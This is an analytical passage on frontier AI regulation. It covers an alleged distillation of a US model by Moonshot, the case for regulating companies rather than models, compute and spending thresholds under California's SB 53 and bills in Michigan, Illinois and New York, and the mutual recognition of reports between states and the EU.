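A dispute in July 2026 shows how governments deal with foreign open-weight developers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that he also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and export restrictions.

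Those threats depend on chips, money and trade, over which the federal government has some power and a state attorney general has much less. California could argue that a company has "deployed" a model there if anyone in the state can download its weights. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and would find it even harder to learn of an incident in a foreign laboratory. The EU requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the Union before placing a model on the market, which gives the Commission a contact. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, though it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

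If the allegation about K3 is true, the case also exposes a weakness in the EU's compute count, which need not include the teacher model's training. A foreign developer might therefore owe no notice for a distilled model that copies much of a frontier model's ability.

### The argument for regulating the company

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the company, not the model, the main target of frontier regulation. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A pill that has left the factory does not become riskier because of what the manufacturer does later. Regulators can therefore approve drugs one at a time but have to supervise banks as institutions. A developer that keeps retraining its models, giving them new tools and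 using them in its own research looks more like a bank.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some serious risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.
2. Other risks come from combinations. A highly capable agent with no hazardous knowledge may be fairly safe, and so may a weak model trained on dangerous biology, until somebody uses the two together.
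3. Rules about models require legislators to say what a model is, when a changed model counts as new, and which compute belongs to it. The answers go out of date and may differ from state to state.
4. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do, and officials with no technical training can follow it.
5. So the law should identify companies by a feature such as research spending, and then require them to deal with the risks of everything they do.

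Step 3 becomes harder as AI takes over AI research. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP discovers a better architecture, and its developer uses that architecture to train an equally capable successor with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because a covered model made it possible, and what should happen if human researchers contributed half the idea. These questions don't arise if the rule covers companies instead of models. The developer would report at regular intervals on dangerous new capabilities in any of its models, and between those reports if it made a decision likely to increase such capabilities substantially.

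*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly suggests, though for a narrower reason, that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or "model families". A developer may build many models that differ only by a little fine-tuning, and separate paperwork for each would be redundant.

California's SB 53 combines model-based and company-based regulation. A company comes under the law because of a model it develops, but its framework must then cover company-wide matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step. The definition of a new model still matters under SB 53 because a release report is required for each "substantially modified" version, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

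A law aimed at the biggest spenders misses everyone else. This is a more serious objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal than evasion by splitting up, most of which can be handled with a rule like SB 53's on affiliates. If the ability to design a biological weapon spreads to models well behind the frontier, the danger will come from companies that spend $50 million a year, which a $1 billion trigger will not cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as perhaps the more worrying objection. They reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own that need rules, and that society should invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier.

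I think this objection also applies to a compute threshold, since a model cheap enough to fall below a spending threshold will often fall below 10^26 FLOP as well.

Whichever general test a legislature uses, this is a reason to add a power to designate particular developers or models, as the EU has done.

### Sparing small companies without missing a dangerous one

A lower cut-off covers more of the companies that can least afford the fixed costs of compliance, while a higher one makes it more likely that a dangerous developer has no duties. California's legislators knowingly took the second risk in SB 53. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

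An earlier version of the act, quoted by CSIS, included a partial remedy. If the attorney general found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have had to report this to the legislature and propose a response. The legislature would still have had to pass a law before those developers counted as large. The final act leaves only the Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

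A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a model that cost as little as $5 million in compute, but only if its developer had spent more than $100 million on compute for its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim is to cover cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose final training run cost far less than the experiments behind it. The bill would exempt a small team that trained one model on a small budget. It would also not cover the hazardous model in the second hard case, which would cost only about $3.5 million at the price used earlier.

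A legislature can also phase in duties for small developers. A start-up could have to file a short notice when it sets its training budget, and would also have to report incidents from the first day of training. It would need a framework before staff used the model widely, and an audit a year later. The 90 days Illinois allows for a first audit are a modest version of this. But a company would face the least scrutiny over its first frontier model, when its staff have the least experience. Letting newcomers write shorter documents would be safer than letting them ignore a whole category of risk.

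A shared template saves a small company drafting time and makes its report easier to compare with others. The Illinois bill would help with comparison by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

Small developers need the most help with testing, because they may not be able to hire a virologist or a team of hackers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates the largest companies' models, and it could do the same for newcomers. Officials would then see the results first-hand, which they do not under a disclosure law. But government testers are scarce, and testing a start-up's model would leave them less time for more capable ones.

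SB 53 also calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers, but the planning depends on funding from the legislature. The state could let small developers run safety tests on the cluster, though the statute does not mention that use.

California, New York and Illinois have begun to recognize reports made to another jurisdiction, but only under federal rules. California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The New York State Senate text does the same, but requires the developer to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as the federal one. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, compliance with a suitable federal law can count for the whole act, but the condition is stricter because the federal law must also require independent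 audits. Congress has passed no law that would qualify.

None of the three statutes lets a developer substitute another state's report or a European one. This matters little between the states, because a company can post the same framework for all of them. Recognition between the states and the EU would save more work but be harder to arrange. The Code of Practice's model report covers more risks than California's release report, but it goes to the AI Office, sometimes weeks after release. California requires a report that the public can read on the day of release. It could accept the European report if the company published a redacted version by then. The AI Office could not accept a Californian framework as it stands, because the framework need not address large-scale manipulation.

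A developer can avoid much of this by writing to the stricter standard each time. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already covers harmful manipulation, which California doesn't require. A start-up could do the same and send one text to both authorities, but it would still have to meet two sets of deadlines and answer questions from each authority.
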